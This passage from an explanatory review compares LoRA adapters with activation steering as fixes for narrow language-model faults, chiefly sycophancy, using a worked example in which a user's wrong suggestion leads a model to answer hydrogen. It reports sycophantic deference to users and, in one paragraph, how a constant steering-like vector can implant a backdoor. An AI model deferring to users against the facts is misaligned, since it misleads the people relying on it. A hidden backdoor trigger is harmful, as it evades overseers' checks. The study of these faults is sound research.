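# Correcting narrow failures in language models: low-rank fine-tuning of chosen layers compared with activation steering

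## Narrow failures and two ways to correct them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what it writes. Developers often end up with a model that works well except for a narrow failure, which is a specific, identified error with examples that show when it occurs and when it does not. The model might agree with users who are wrong or, like the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, repeat itself until it reaches its length limit.

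Retraining a whole model to remove one fault takes a lot of compute and risks damaging behavior that already worked. Researchers have two remedies that need less compute. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small change to some of the weights. Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while the model runs, without changing the weights.

### A model that gives way

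Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of sycophancy in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, and it correctly chose helium. When they asked again with an added sentence saying that the user believed the answer was (B), hydrogen, the model chose hydrogen.

To measure how often a stated wrong opinion changes a model's correct answer, the test used only science and medicine questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, that the model could answer unaided. It also excluded any question where the model stuck to a letter instead of following the content when the answer letters and texts were swapped around. On 32.8% of the remaining questions, at least one of the three wrong options, stated as an opinion, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, change its answer. A single wrong opinion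 picked at random would probably change fewer answers.

The definition also has to say when the failure does not occur, which is easier to forget. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user expresses a belief, the model shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy or independent judgement. Politeness and genuine agreement don't count. The examples for a repair therefore have to include users who are right, such as one who suggests helium, because otherwise a repair that made the model contradict everybody would get a perfect score.

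### Why the answer is wrong

A model that answers "hydrogen" may never have learned that the answer is "helium", and so adopted the user's opinion. The fact may instead be stored in its weights, but the question doesn't elicit it. Or the model may readily answer "helium" but abandon that answer whenever a user disagrees, which is a harmful habit. A count of wrong answers doesn't distinguish between these cases.

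*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model lacks from facts that it has stored but cannot recall. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original Wikipedia context in more than half of the attempts they could grade. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, yet could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Training favours Wikipedia, so the share of missing facts is surely higher for obscure subjects. The researchers argue that missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, while failed recall calls for later training that improves access to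 stored facts.

A sycophantic model changes its answers under pressure from a user. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked each question in six languages, first without pressure and then with it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a correct answer in 23.4% of trials and changed an answer that was already wrong in 41.2%. They interpret the larger figure as the model deferring because it doesn't know the answer. They conclude that such a model needs more competence, while one that abandons correct answers needs more resistance to pressure.

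The larger figure can include cases where changing the answer was sensible. The simulated users said things like "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer," without suggesting a wrong answer. If the first answer was wrong, the user was right and the model had good reason to change it. The 23.4% figure is the relevant one for the helium example.

Evidence from inside the models supports treating that example as a habit. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a small set of attention heads (units that carry information between tokens) that signal a statement is wrong even while the model agrees with it. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy, which went from 69% to 70%. Chen, Ying and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after its training as an assistant and found that the effect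 of the heads that carry a user's opinion had more than doubled, while the heads that retrieve the answer had hardly changed.

This is the case that suits a small correction, because the model doesn't need to learn anything about helium. A steering vector is the same list of numbers for every question, so it can't supply thousands of missing facts, but it can make the model more or less likely to behave in a particular way.

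### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B it holds 4,096 numbers. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector r:

r_new = r + Attention(r) + MLP(r + Attention(r))

Attention moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query matrix turns a token's vector into a kind of search request, and the key matrix turns each available token's vector into a label to match against that request. The value matrix computes what to copy from the matching tokens, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. Each attention head uses its own slice of these matrices. In the helium example, certain heads copy the user's preference to the last token of the prompt,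 where the model computes its answer.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It has two matrices in older transformers and three in Llama-style models, called up, gate and down. The up and gate matrices each expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The model applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output, then multiplies it number by number with the up matrix's output, so the gate controls how much of each number passes. The down matrix compresses the product back to 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream.

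The attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix are the matrices that write into the residual stream. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) edits only these two because a change to their output is in the same space as a steering vector.

### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way to fine-tune a model without touching its original weights. For a weight matrix W, they train a correction:

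W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W turns k inputs into d outputs, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the change can move the output, and it is far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the scale of the change. Together, A and B are called a LoRA adapter.

With rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the adapter adds α(a·x)b to the output. The direction is always b, but the amount depends on the input because a·x is large for some inputs and near zero for others.

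Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model is initially unchanged. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then adjusts A and B to make the desired text more probable, while W stays frozen. In the training examples for the helium fault, the model would answer "helium" when a user suggests hydrogen and agree when a user suggests helium. After training, a developer can add the scaled product of A and B to W, so the corrected model runs as fast as the original.

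Hu and colleagues note that one can apply the method to any subset of the weight matrices, though they adapted only attention matrices. A targeted adapter changes only chosen layers or matrices, but every token of every conversation still passes through the altered matrices. If the change is to do nothing when the user is right, training has to produce an A that gives values near zero in those cases.

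The savings are easy to work out. An adapter has r × (inputs + outputs) parameters, against inputs × outputs for the full matrix, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. For a down matrix with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs:

| What changes | Numbers to set | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The whole down matrix | 58,720,256 | 100% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 147,456 | 0.25% |
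| Rank-1 adapter | 18,432 | 0.03% |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.007% |

The difference between the last two rows is 14,336 numbers, which is the row a, the part that reads the input.

Changing a small number of weights can have a large effect. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) cites a result in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 of the looping model's weights, about 0.016% of them, and raised that model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

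### Steering vectors

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, describe the most common recipe. It begins with pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with the letter of the honest one. The researcher runs both through the model and records the residual stream h at the answer letter in one layer. Subtracting the honest recording from the sycophantic one gives a difference for that pair, and averaging over all the pairs gives the steering vector:

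v = average of (h_sycophantic − h_honest)

This is the difference of means. The difference for a single pair also contains a good deal about that pair's subject, such as hydrogen and helium. Averaging over hundreds of questions on different subjects largely removes that content and leaves what the pairs have in common.

To use the vector, the researcher adds it back at the chosen layer as the model writes its reply:

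h' = h + c·v

The number c is the steering strength. A positive value makes this model more sycophantic and a negative value makes it less so. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with a user who proposed eating only dessert at every meal. With steering at layer 13, the model called the diet a great idea when c = 2 and declined to recommend it when c = −2.

The averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locus* that the vector inherits every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, wanted or not. If the sycophantic answers were longer, the vector would partly represent length. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) guard against one such unwanted difference by rearranging the options so that both prompts in a pair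 end in the same letter. That letter stands for the user's wrong answer in one prompt and for the answer the model gives unprompted in the other. They built 200 pairs this way.

Steering strength gives less precise control than the formula suggests. Panickssery and colleagues found that large values degrade the text, and kept to a modest range. Sycophancy was difficult to control even in that range. On multiple-choice questions, both adding and subtracting the vector made Llama 2 13B less sycophantic. The average probability it gave the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added. Chen, Feng and colleagues tested difference-of-means steering on Gemma-2-9B and got honest answers to 38.3%, 13.4% and 23.2% of one set of questions at strengths of 80, 120 and 180. They were promoting a rival method, but that doesn't easily explain why honesty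 fell and then rose as strength increased. The choice of layer matters too. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, found that steering at some layers did worse than not steering at all.

Computing a vector from activations in this way requires no training. The researcher only runs the model and takes averages, and does not test as part of the calculation whether adding the vector will produce the right answer. Researchers can instead train the vector's values by gradient descent on the desired output, as they would train an adapter. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) comes close to this. It uses gradient descent on 7,111 of a looping model's own answers to find an edit to 4,096 weights that in effect adds a nearly constant vector. Sun and colleagues do the reverse, calculating rank-1 weight edits directly from steering vectors without training. An experiment that compares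 a trained adapter with a difference of means therefore varies both the form of the correction and the method of finding it.

### Judging a correction

For any correction there are three things to ask: does it remove the failure, what else changes, and does it hold on new inputs?

Counting wrong agreements is not enough to show that the failure is gone. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) separately tracks answers that change from correct to incorrect and from correct to "uncertain". If a model used to switch to "hydrogen" under pressure and now says that it cannot tell, it has stopped agreeing with the wrong answer but still does not give its original correct one.

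Any change in behaviour other than the intended correction is a side effect. The one most closely related to the correction is over-correction, where a model corrected for sycophancy starts to contradict users who are right. Others are less closely related, and a single benchmark can miss them. When Tallini and colleagues applied their own steering method to the model deepseek-7b, its sycophancy score fell from 57.0 to 14.9, and its accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU hardly moved, from 0.514 to 0.513. But its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, nearly doubled, from 10.7 to 20.4.

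Reliability is how consistently the intended correction appears across inputs, rewordings, attacks and later training. The helium fault shows why new wording should be tested separately. When the user described hydrogen without naming it, Chen, Ying and colleagues found that eight of the ten most influential early attention heads were the same as before. When the user suggested no answer and just asked "Are you sure?", only four were the same. A correction built from examples of users stating opinions could well leave the model just as ready to give way when a user only expresses doubt, and testing it only on stated opinions would not reveal this.

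## When a low-rank edit and a steering vector do the same thing

A change to a weight matrix affects a model only through the activations that the matrix produces. We can therefore compare a low-rank edit with a steering vector on any input by working out what each adds to the same activation and checking whether the additions match.

### One direction, two ways to set the amount

Take a matrix W whose output goes straight into the residual stream, such as the MLP down matrix. Writing s for the adapter's scale α/r, the output for an input x becomes

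rank-1 adapter: Wx + s(a·x)b

steering: Wx + c·v

A rank-1 edit adds s(a·x)b to the output and a steering vector adds cv, so the two have the same effect when b = v and s(a·x) = c for every input. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, describe a rank-1 adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. A higher-rank adapter adds several such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes reading each row of A as a measure of how well the input matches some condition, and the corresponding column of B as the direction to steer in when it does.

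A steering vector can also be written exactly as a change to the model's parameters. Many linear layers compute Wx plus a bias, a fixed list of numbers. Adding c·v to the layer's output is the same as adding c·v to its bias, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*. A developer could therefore store a steering vector permanently in the bias. Standard LoRA changes only W.

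A rank-1 adapter can still produce a nearly constant output over the activations that occur in the model, though not over every conceivable input, because a·x doubles when x doubles. Language models tend to have a few outlier directions, where activations are far larger than elsewhere and nearly the same for every input. If a lies along one of these, a·x can stay within about 6% of 1, and setting b = v then nearly reproduces the steering vector. Someone who knows the outlier direction can write this adapter by hand, without training. Because its strength varies, the adapter is slightly worse than the steering vector, so it is mainly useful when software supports adapters but not vectors.

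The reverse doesn't work. No single vector can reproduce an adapter whose a·x is large for some inputs and zero for others.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of 4,096. The first is 1 when the user's claim conflicts with the answer the model has retrieved, and 0 otherwise. The second is the model's tendency to agree, with negative numbers meaning disagreement. W passes both numbers through unchanged.

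The input is (1, 1) when the user suggests hydrogen and (0, 1) when the user suggests helium. The correction should make the second number negative for hydrogen and leave the result for helium unchanged. The adapter has s = 1, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, −2), and the steering vector is v = (0, −2) with strength c = 1.

| User's suggestion | Input | Output before correction | With the adapter | With steering |
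|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen (wrong) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Helium (right) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

For helium, a·x is zero, so the adapter adds nothing. Steering still adds (0, −2), which makes the model contradict a user who is right.

The row a gates the correction, which is the main theoretical reason to expect an adapter to be narrower than a vector. The gate works here only because the input contains a number that differs between the two users. Real models probably have a similar signal, as Pandey's error-signalling attention heads suggest.

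The gate is crude, though. It has no threshold, so a conflict signal of 0.1 produces a tenth of the correction. It can also go negative. If the first number were −1, the adapter would add (0, 2) and make the model agree more.

Training also might not find a = (1, 0), even though the adapter's form allows it. Gradient descent changes a by multiples of the inputs it trains on, so if a starts near zero and the training data contain only the hydrogen case, a ends up proportional to (1, 1). Then a·x for helium is half of what it is for hydrogen. An adapter that gives hydrogen the full correction of (0, −2) gives helium (0, −1), and the tendency to agree with a correct user falls from 1 to 0. Adding the helium case to the data makes the correction narrow, because training then penalises any lost agreement there and pushes a towards (1, 0).

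### Removing a direction

Some steering methods remove a direction from an activation instead of adding one. If v has length 1, removing it from an output y means subtracting the part of y that lies along v, which leaves y − (v·y)v. Applied to everything that a matrix writes, this gives

W' = (I − vvᵀ)W = W − v(vᵀW)

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and vvᵀ picks out the part along v. The change is a rank-1 edit with b = −v and a = Wᵀv. It requires no training, only a choice of v.

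For this edit, a·x equals v·(Wx), the amount of v in the matrix's original output, and the edit removes exactly that amount. An output with 3 units of v loses all 3, and an output with none is unchanged. Steering with c = −3 would also bring the amount of v in the first output to zero, but it would push the amount in the second to −3.

Removal therefore has a gate, but we can't choose what the gate responds to. In the worked example, removing the direction (0, 1) reduces the tendency to agree from 1 to 0 for both users. This happens because the gate responds to how strongly the model is agreeing, which is the same whether the user is right or wrong.

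The same algebra applies when part of the activation h is removed just before a weight matrix W. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) shows that replacing h with (I − βVUᵀ)h is equivalent to replacing W with W − βWVUᵀ, where V and U are thin matrices with K columns and β sets the strength. The edit has rank at most K. The paper notes that this equality holds at one location and does not make the intervention equivalent to a trained LoRA adapter across a nonlinear transformer. If a gate applies the removal only to some inputs, it no longer equals a fixed weight edit even at that location.

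Editing one matrix removes v only from what that matrix writes. The residual stream is a running sum, so any other matrix that writes to it can add v back. To keep v out of the stream entirely, you have to edit the token embeddings and every attention output and MLP down matrix, which is 65 matrices in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Each edit has rank 1, but together they change every layer, unlike an adapter targeted at a few layers.

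### Where the match breaks down

So far W has written directly into the residual stream. Query and key matrices affect it only indirectly, by determining which tokens a head copies from. When they are edited, the change in what the head adds to the stream therefore depends on what else the prompt contains. An edit that makes a head attend less to the user's opinion might make it copy from the question in one prompt and from an earlier reply in another.

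*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (ICML 2026) proves that in linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step, a rank-1 edit to a value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along a single direction, whatever the data, though the size of the shift can vary with the input. A rank-1 edit to a query or key matrix produces shifts whose direction depends on the context. In the paper's experiments, query and key edits also needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all four matrices were trainable, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully to the result, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output changes. An adapter on all the attention matrices is therefore hard to summarise as a vector.

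The MLP's up and gate matrices have a different complication, because a nonlinear function follows the gate matrix. ReLU, a simple example, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves it at 0. A constant addition before a nonlinearity can therefore change the output for some inputs and not others, so steering vectors, like adapters, can be selective.

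*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves that a steering correction can take the form of a restricted LoRA-style update, plus a bias, to the matrices that read the steering vector instead of the one that writes it. The proof relies on the network being locally linear and having no residual connection. In a real transformer, the added vector stays in the residual stream and reaches every later layer, so folding it into the matrices that read it would take a correction in each of those layers.

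Steering software can also add a vector to some tokens and skip others. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector as the model writes its reply. A bias would shift the prompt tokens too, and so would an adapter merged into the weights, unless its vector *a* happened to respond to something that differs between prompt and reply.

### Attempts at a common theory

Xu and colleagues put these methods into a single formula:

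h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (bias + m₂Δbias)

LoRA changes the first bracket, steering changes the second, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both. The numbers m₁ and m₂ are strengths, so a trained adapter can be scaled up or down just as a steering vector can.

The formula by itself predicts little about behaviour, so Xu and colleagues varied the strength of all three kinds of change in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured preference, the log-odds of a prewritten completion showing the target trait against one showing its opposite, and utility, the log-odds that the model writes either of the two. For every method, preference rose linearly at small strengths, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

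Their explanation rests on two assumptions. The first is that preference and utility are independent for a given prompt. The second is that activations for inputs the model handles well lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further a correction pushes it from that manifold. The second assumption is plausible and fits the degraded text that people see at high steering strengths. The first fits sycophancy poorly. On the helium question, the sycophantic completion is also the wrong answer, so a preference for it can't be independent of competence. The utility measure is also harsh, since it counts a good reply as a loss if it is worded differently.

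Two methods can also produce curves of the same shape while changing different answers. For example, an adapter that changes only the hydrogen reply and a vector that changes both replies could produce very similar averages.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare making a small change to an MLP's weights with making a small change to its input. They expand the MLP to first order, keeping only the terms proportional to the change. The terms correspond except for (ΔW_down)z, where z is the input to the down-projection matrix. Steering before the MLP can't supply this term, but steering after it can. They recommend steering after the whole block, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream, because that output made up only 40–70% of the block's total magnitude in the Llama model they measured.

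With steering at this point, they report accuracy within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04% of the parameters. But their "steering" is a small learned function of the activation, such as W₂φ(W₁h), which can do different things to different inputs, so the result is very little evidence about constant vectors.

They also show that even this flexible steering and weight updates can express different functions. An example adapted from theirs, with a single number x as input, shows why. Suppose a block outputs x + w·ReLU(x), where x comes through the residual connection and w·ReLU(x) comes from the MLP, and the desired output is |x|.

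- Changing w doesn't help with an input of −2, because ReLU gives 0 and the output stays −2.
- Multiplying the block's output by −1 fixes −2. With w = 1, though, it also turns the output for an input of 2 into −4.
- Setting w = −2 and then multiplying by −1 gives 2 for both inputs.

Adila and colleagues trained both kinds of change together. At first the two learned the same directions, so combining them helped little. With an added constraint that made them learn different directions, the combination outperformed either method alone by up to 3.8%.

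Converting an adapter into a steering vector is a more direct way to find out how much of its effect a vector can reproduce. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) do this in *First-Order Steering* by treating a hidden activation as a function of the adapter's strength. The derivative at zero strength gives a shift for each input, and averaging these shifts over a dataset gives a steering vector. The conversion introduces two errors, both bounded. One comes from curvature in the activation's response to adapter strength, and its bound grows with the square of the strength. The other comes from the averaging and vanishes only if the adapter shifts the activation identically for every input.

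In the worked example, the adapter shifts hydrogen by (0, −2) and helium by (0, 0), so the average shift is (0, −1). Adding this average as a steering vector at strength 1 leaves the tendency to agree at 0 for both users, which half corrects the hydrogen fault and half damages the helium answer. Kunda and colleagues report that their vectors control behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods, but averaging removes the adapter's ability to treat these two users differently.

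### Trained vectors against trained weights

For mathematical reasoning, the input-dependent part appears to matter little in practice. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compared steering vectors with full fine-tuning, using reinforcement learning, which trains the model to favour the kinds of attempts that score well. The vectors achieved similar gains for nearly all pairs of model and dataset. In most cases where a gap remained, LoRA closed it. The paper attributes this to LoRA's finer control over what enters the residual stream, but LoRA also had more numbers to train, which could explain it too.

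Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a steering vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It and tested each vector on six mathematics benchmarks. The vectors improved performance at most layers. No single-layer vector matched a set of vectors at all layers when the model sampled its answers at random, but several did when the model always took the most probable token.

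In the Qwen model, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap to full training. Its largest effect was to make the reply more likely to begin with "To". When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, with no steering, accuracy rose by 10–11 points. This was about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain, so a good part of the "reasoning" improvement came from a better opening word. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the favoured opening was "Step". There, adding the word to the prompt did better than the last-layer vector when the model always took the most probable token, probably because the vector stays active after the first word and disturbs the later steps.

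In all of these experiments, the adapter and the vectors have different numbers of parameters. Meral and colleagues used equal numbers, but in diffusion transformers, which generate images and video by gradually removing noise. They took eight models that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning, for example at drawing legible text, and fitted vectors to the original models to match the improved models' outputs. The vectors differed between layers and stages of generation but were the same for every prompt. In the six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

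A LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters as the steering vectors, fitted on the same data, showed no detectable advantage over them on most of the models. On one video model it did clearly worse, recovering 69.7% of the gain against 111.9% for the vectors. Recovering more than 100% is possible because the fit matched outputs, not scores. The vectors also reproduced a side effect of tuning. One tuned model's images had 0.550 times the colour variation of the original's, and the steered images had 0.542 times.

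The result changed when the models had to learn something new. For adapters trained on example pictures of fictional people that the base model could not draw, constant vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. We would expect this if vectors mainly bring out abilities a model already has, and it fits the earlier distinction between a bad habit and a missing fact. However, these experiments used image generators trained on broad goals, and none tried to change the hydrogen answer while leaving the helium answer alone.

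Meral and colleagues also compared ways of finding a vector. For drawing text, vectors that averaged the difference in activations between the tuned and original models recovered 21.5% of the gain from tuning, while the fitted vectors recovered 94.4%. So when a difference-of-means vector does worse than an adapter, a constant vector found another way might still have worked.

### What training finds and what later layers do with it

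*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines fine-tuned models that act on the implications of their training data in situations far from the examples. In many cases, training had produced a LoRA adapter that essentially added a constant vector, pushing the model towards a general concept, which is why the effect spread so widely. Most surprisingly, adding a vector unconditionally was enough to create a backdoor, a behaviour that is supposed to appear only with a particular trigger and so seems to need an adapter that switches on with that trigger. The trained model may well respond only to the trigger because later layers combine the constant vector with the prompt.

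Other adapters don't reduce to a vector. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a forum experiment, trained 48 rank-2 adapters, one per layer, to make a model answer in unusual ways. About a quarter corresponded to a clean vector that averaging could extract. Some of the rest also produced a recognisable behaviour but had no such vector. The adapters were trained to produce novelty, not to correct a fault, so the proportion may be quite different for repairs.

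Later layers can also make a constant shift affect each prompt differently. In one of Meral and colleagues' image models, the shift worked mostly by changing the information that image tokens received from text tokens. When they restored the original text information at that step, only 20.5% of the improvement in drawing text remained. Each image token has its own query, so the same shift to the text tokens' keys changes each image token's attention by a different amount.

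Sinii and colleagues traced the shift through their language models. In Qwen, it reached the next layer almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In later layers, the shifts for different tokens diverged in direction but never became perpendicular. When an early shift reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector that training found for that layer, so the early vector did not work simply by reproducing the later one.

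The effect of steering vectors depends heavily on the layers that receive them, as transfers between related models show. Vectors trained at all layers of the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the Instruct version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did without steering.

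## Experiments on which layers and matrices to change

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven large weight matrices in each, so a developer fixing the helium fault with an adapter on one matrix has 224 to choose from. The developer could instead add a steering vector after any of the 32 layers or in any of the 1,024 attention heads.

Developers choose which layers or matrices to change in four ways. Some choose by matrix type, for example by always adapting the MLP down-projection matrix. Some choose by depth, for example by steering in the middle third of the layers. Others use localization, which means they look for the components that cause the fault and change those. The slowest way is a sweep, which means trying every layer or matrix and keeping the best one.

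### Matrix type

The LoRA paper contains an early comparison of matrix types. Hu and colleagues fixed the number of trainable parameters and adapted either one of GPT-3's attention matrices at a higher rank or several at a lower rank. Adapting the query and value matrices together worked better than adapting only the query matrix or only the key matrix. Adapting only attention matrices became common practice, although this experiment did not compare them with the MLP.

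*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters on the MLP matrices with adapters on the attention matrices. The MLP adapters learned better, even when the attention adapters had a higher rank to make up for their smaller matrices.

Adapters on different matrices are hard to compare completely fairly, because an experiment often can't match both their rank and their number of parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the query matrix is smaller than the down matrix, so an adapter on the query matrix needs rank 18 to have as many parameters as a rank-8 adapter on the down matrix.

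Both comparisons measured how well an adapter learns a whole task. Correcting the helium fault takes much less learning, so the MLP's advantage may not matter there. The user's opinion also reaches the answer through attention heads, so some repairs for sycophancy tune only individual heads.

### Depth

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted trained image classifiers to changed data by fine-tuning one block of layers at a time. The best block depended on what had changed. It was the first block for corrupted images, such as blurred ones; a middle block for new varieties of familiar categories; and the last block when the relation between features and labels had changed. It makes sense that the best block is near the stage the change affects, since early layers process the raw image and late layers turn features into a label.

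A language model's fault is harder to trace to a particular stage of its computation. Sycophancy might start where certain attention heads detect the user's opinion, or later, where the model weighs that opinion against the answer it has retrieved. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments on the model's internals.

### Activation patching, step by step

The main tool for localization is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. For the helium fault it works like this:

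1. Write two prompts that differ only in the user's suggestion, which is hydrogen in one and helium in the other. Run the model on the helium prompt and save every attention head's output.
2. Run the model on the hydrogen prompt and record the probabilities of the answers "helium" and "hydrogen".
3. Run the hydrogen prompt again, but replace one head's output with the saved output from the helium prompt. Let the model compute everything after that head as usual.
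4. Measure how far the replacement raised the probability of "helium" relative to "hydrogen".
5. Repeat this for every head and for many pairs of prompts, then average the results for each head.

A head with a large average effect helps carry the user's suggestion into the answer, while a head whose output differs between the two prompts without affecting the answer scores about zero. The method can miss heads that have the same function, because replacing one leaves the other in place.

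The answer here is a single word. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extended patching to long replies. In their sycophancy task, a user presents a haiku, says "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. The model flatters the first user and criticises the poem for the second. The researchers ran the "love" prompt with one head's output taken from the "hate" prompt, and scored the head as

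score = log P(critical reply) − log P(flattering reply)

where P is the probability that the patched model writes the whole reply. They then steered the heads with the highest scores.

Patching needs a separate run for every head, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. It multiplies the change in each head's output by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that output. This is a linear approximation, but in these experiments the heads found this way were as useful as those found by full patching.

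Causal tracing is a version of patching for stored facts. Meng and colleagues used it to design ROME, a method for rewriting single facts, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Normally the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" brings that down to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token, usually in several adjacent layers at once, and sees how much of the probability comes back:

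tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring some MLP outputs raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.5. On average, the largest effects were in early MLP layers. ROME therefore makes a rank-1 change to the down matrix of one preset layer (by default layer 6 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). In the notation for rank-1 adapters, a responds to the subject and b produces the new answer.

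### Does localization find the best place to edit?

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J got right and used ROME to replace each one with a falsehood, at each of nine layers separately. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

The tracing effect was a poor predictor of success. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

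Hase and colleagues report that ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the last layer failing. This makes the figure less impressive, because there was very little variation at the other layers for tracing to predict.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the result also held for other measures, including whether the edit carried over to reworded prompts and whether it left similar subjects alone. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely than inserting a falsehood does, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across tasks and editing methods, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The relationship was closest in a task built to imitate tracing, which trained the model to give the right answer despite the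 noise, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

One of several possible replies, which Hase and colleagues favour, is that tracing shows where a model carries information, while an editor needs to know where a change will alter the output. These can be different places because the residual stream is a running sum. If heads in layer 14 add 3 units towards "hydrogen", an adapter in layer 20 can subtract 3 units without changing those heads. It would miss only the effects that the signal had already had through the layers in between.

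Another reply is that tracing can help choose a reasonable default token and layer, even if it can't pick the best layer for an individual fact. ROME works better on average when it targets the last token of the subject, as tracing suggests, and edits at layer 6, which was chosen from averaged tracing results, had a success score of 99%.

The third reply is that facts may be a special case. Hase and colleagues studied short factual prompts in two older models and edited only MLP layers. Localization might plausibly help more with sycophancy, a habit that depends partly on attention heads, but this needs separate evidence.

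The experiment also shows a problem with the common practice of editing a component and treating the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation that the component was the right one. If edits at most other layers work just as well, the change is very weak evidence for that conclusion.

### Sweeping 160 sites

A sweep tests corrections directly, without first identifying what causes the fault. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a large one in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, after finding a flaw in how earlier studies had trained their edits. Those studies typically trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned, so later facts overwrote earlier ones.

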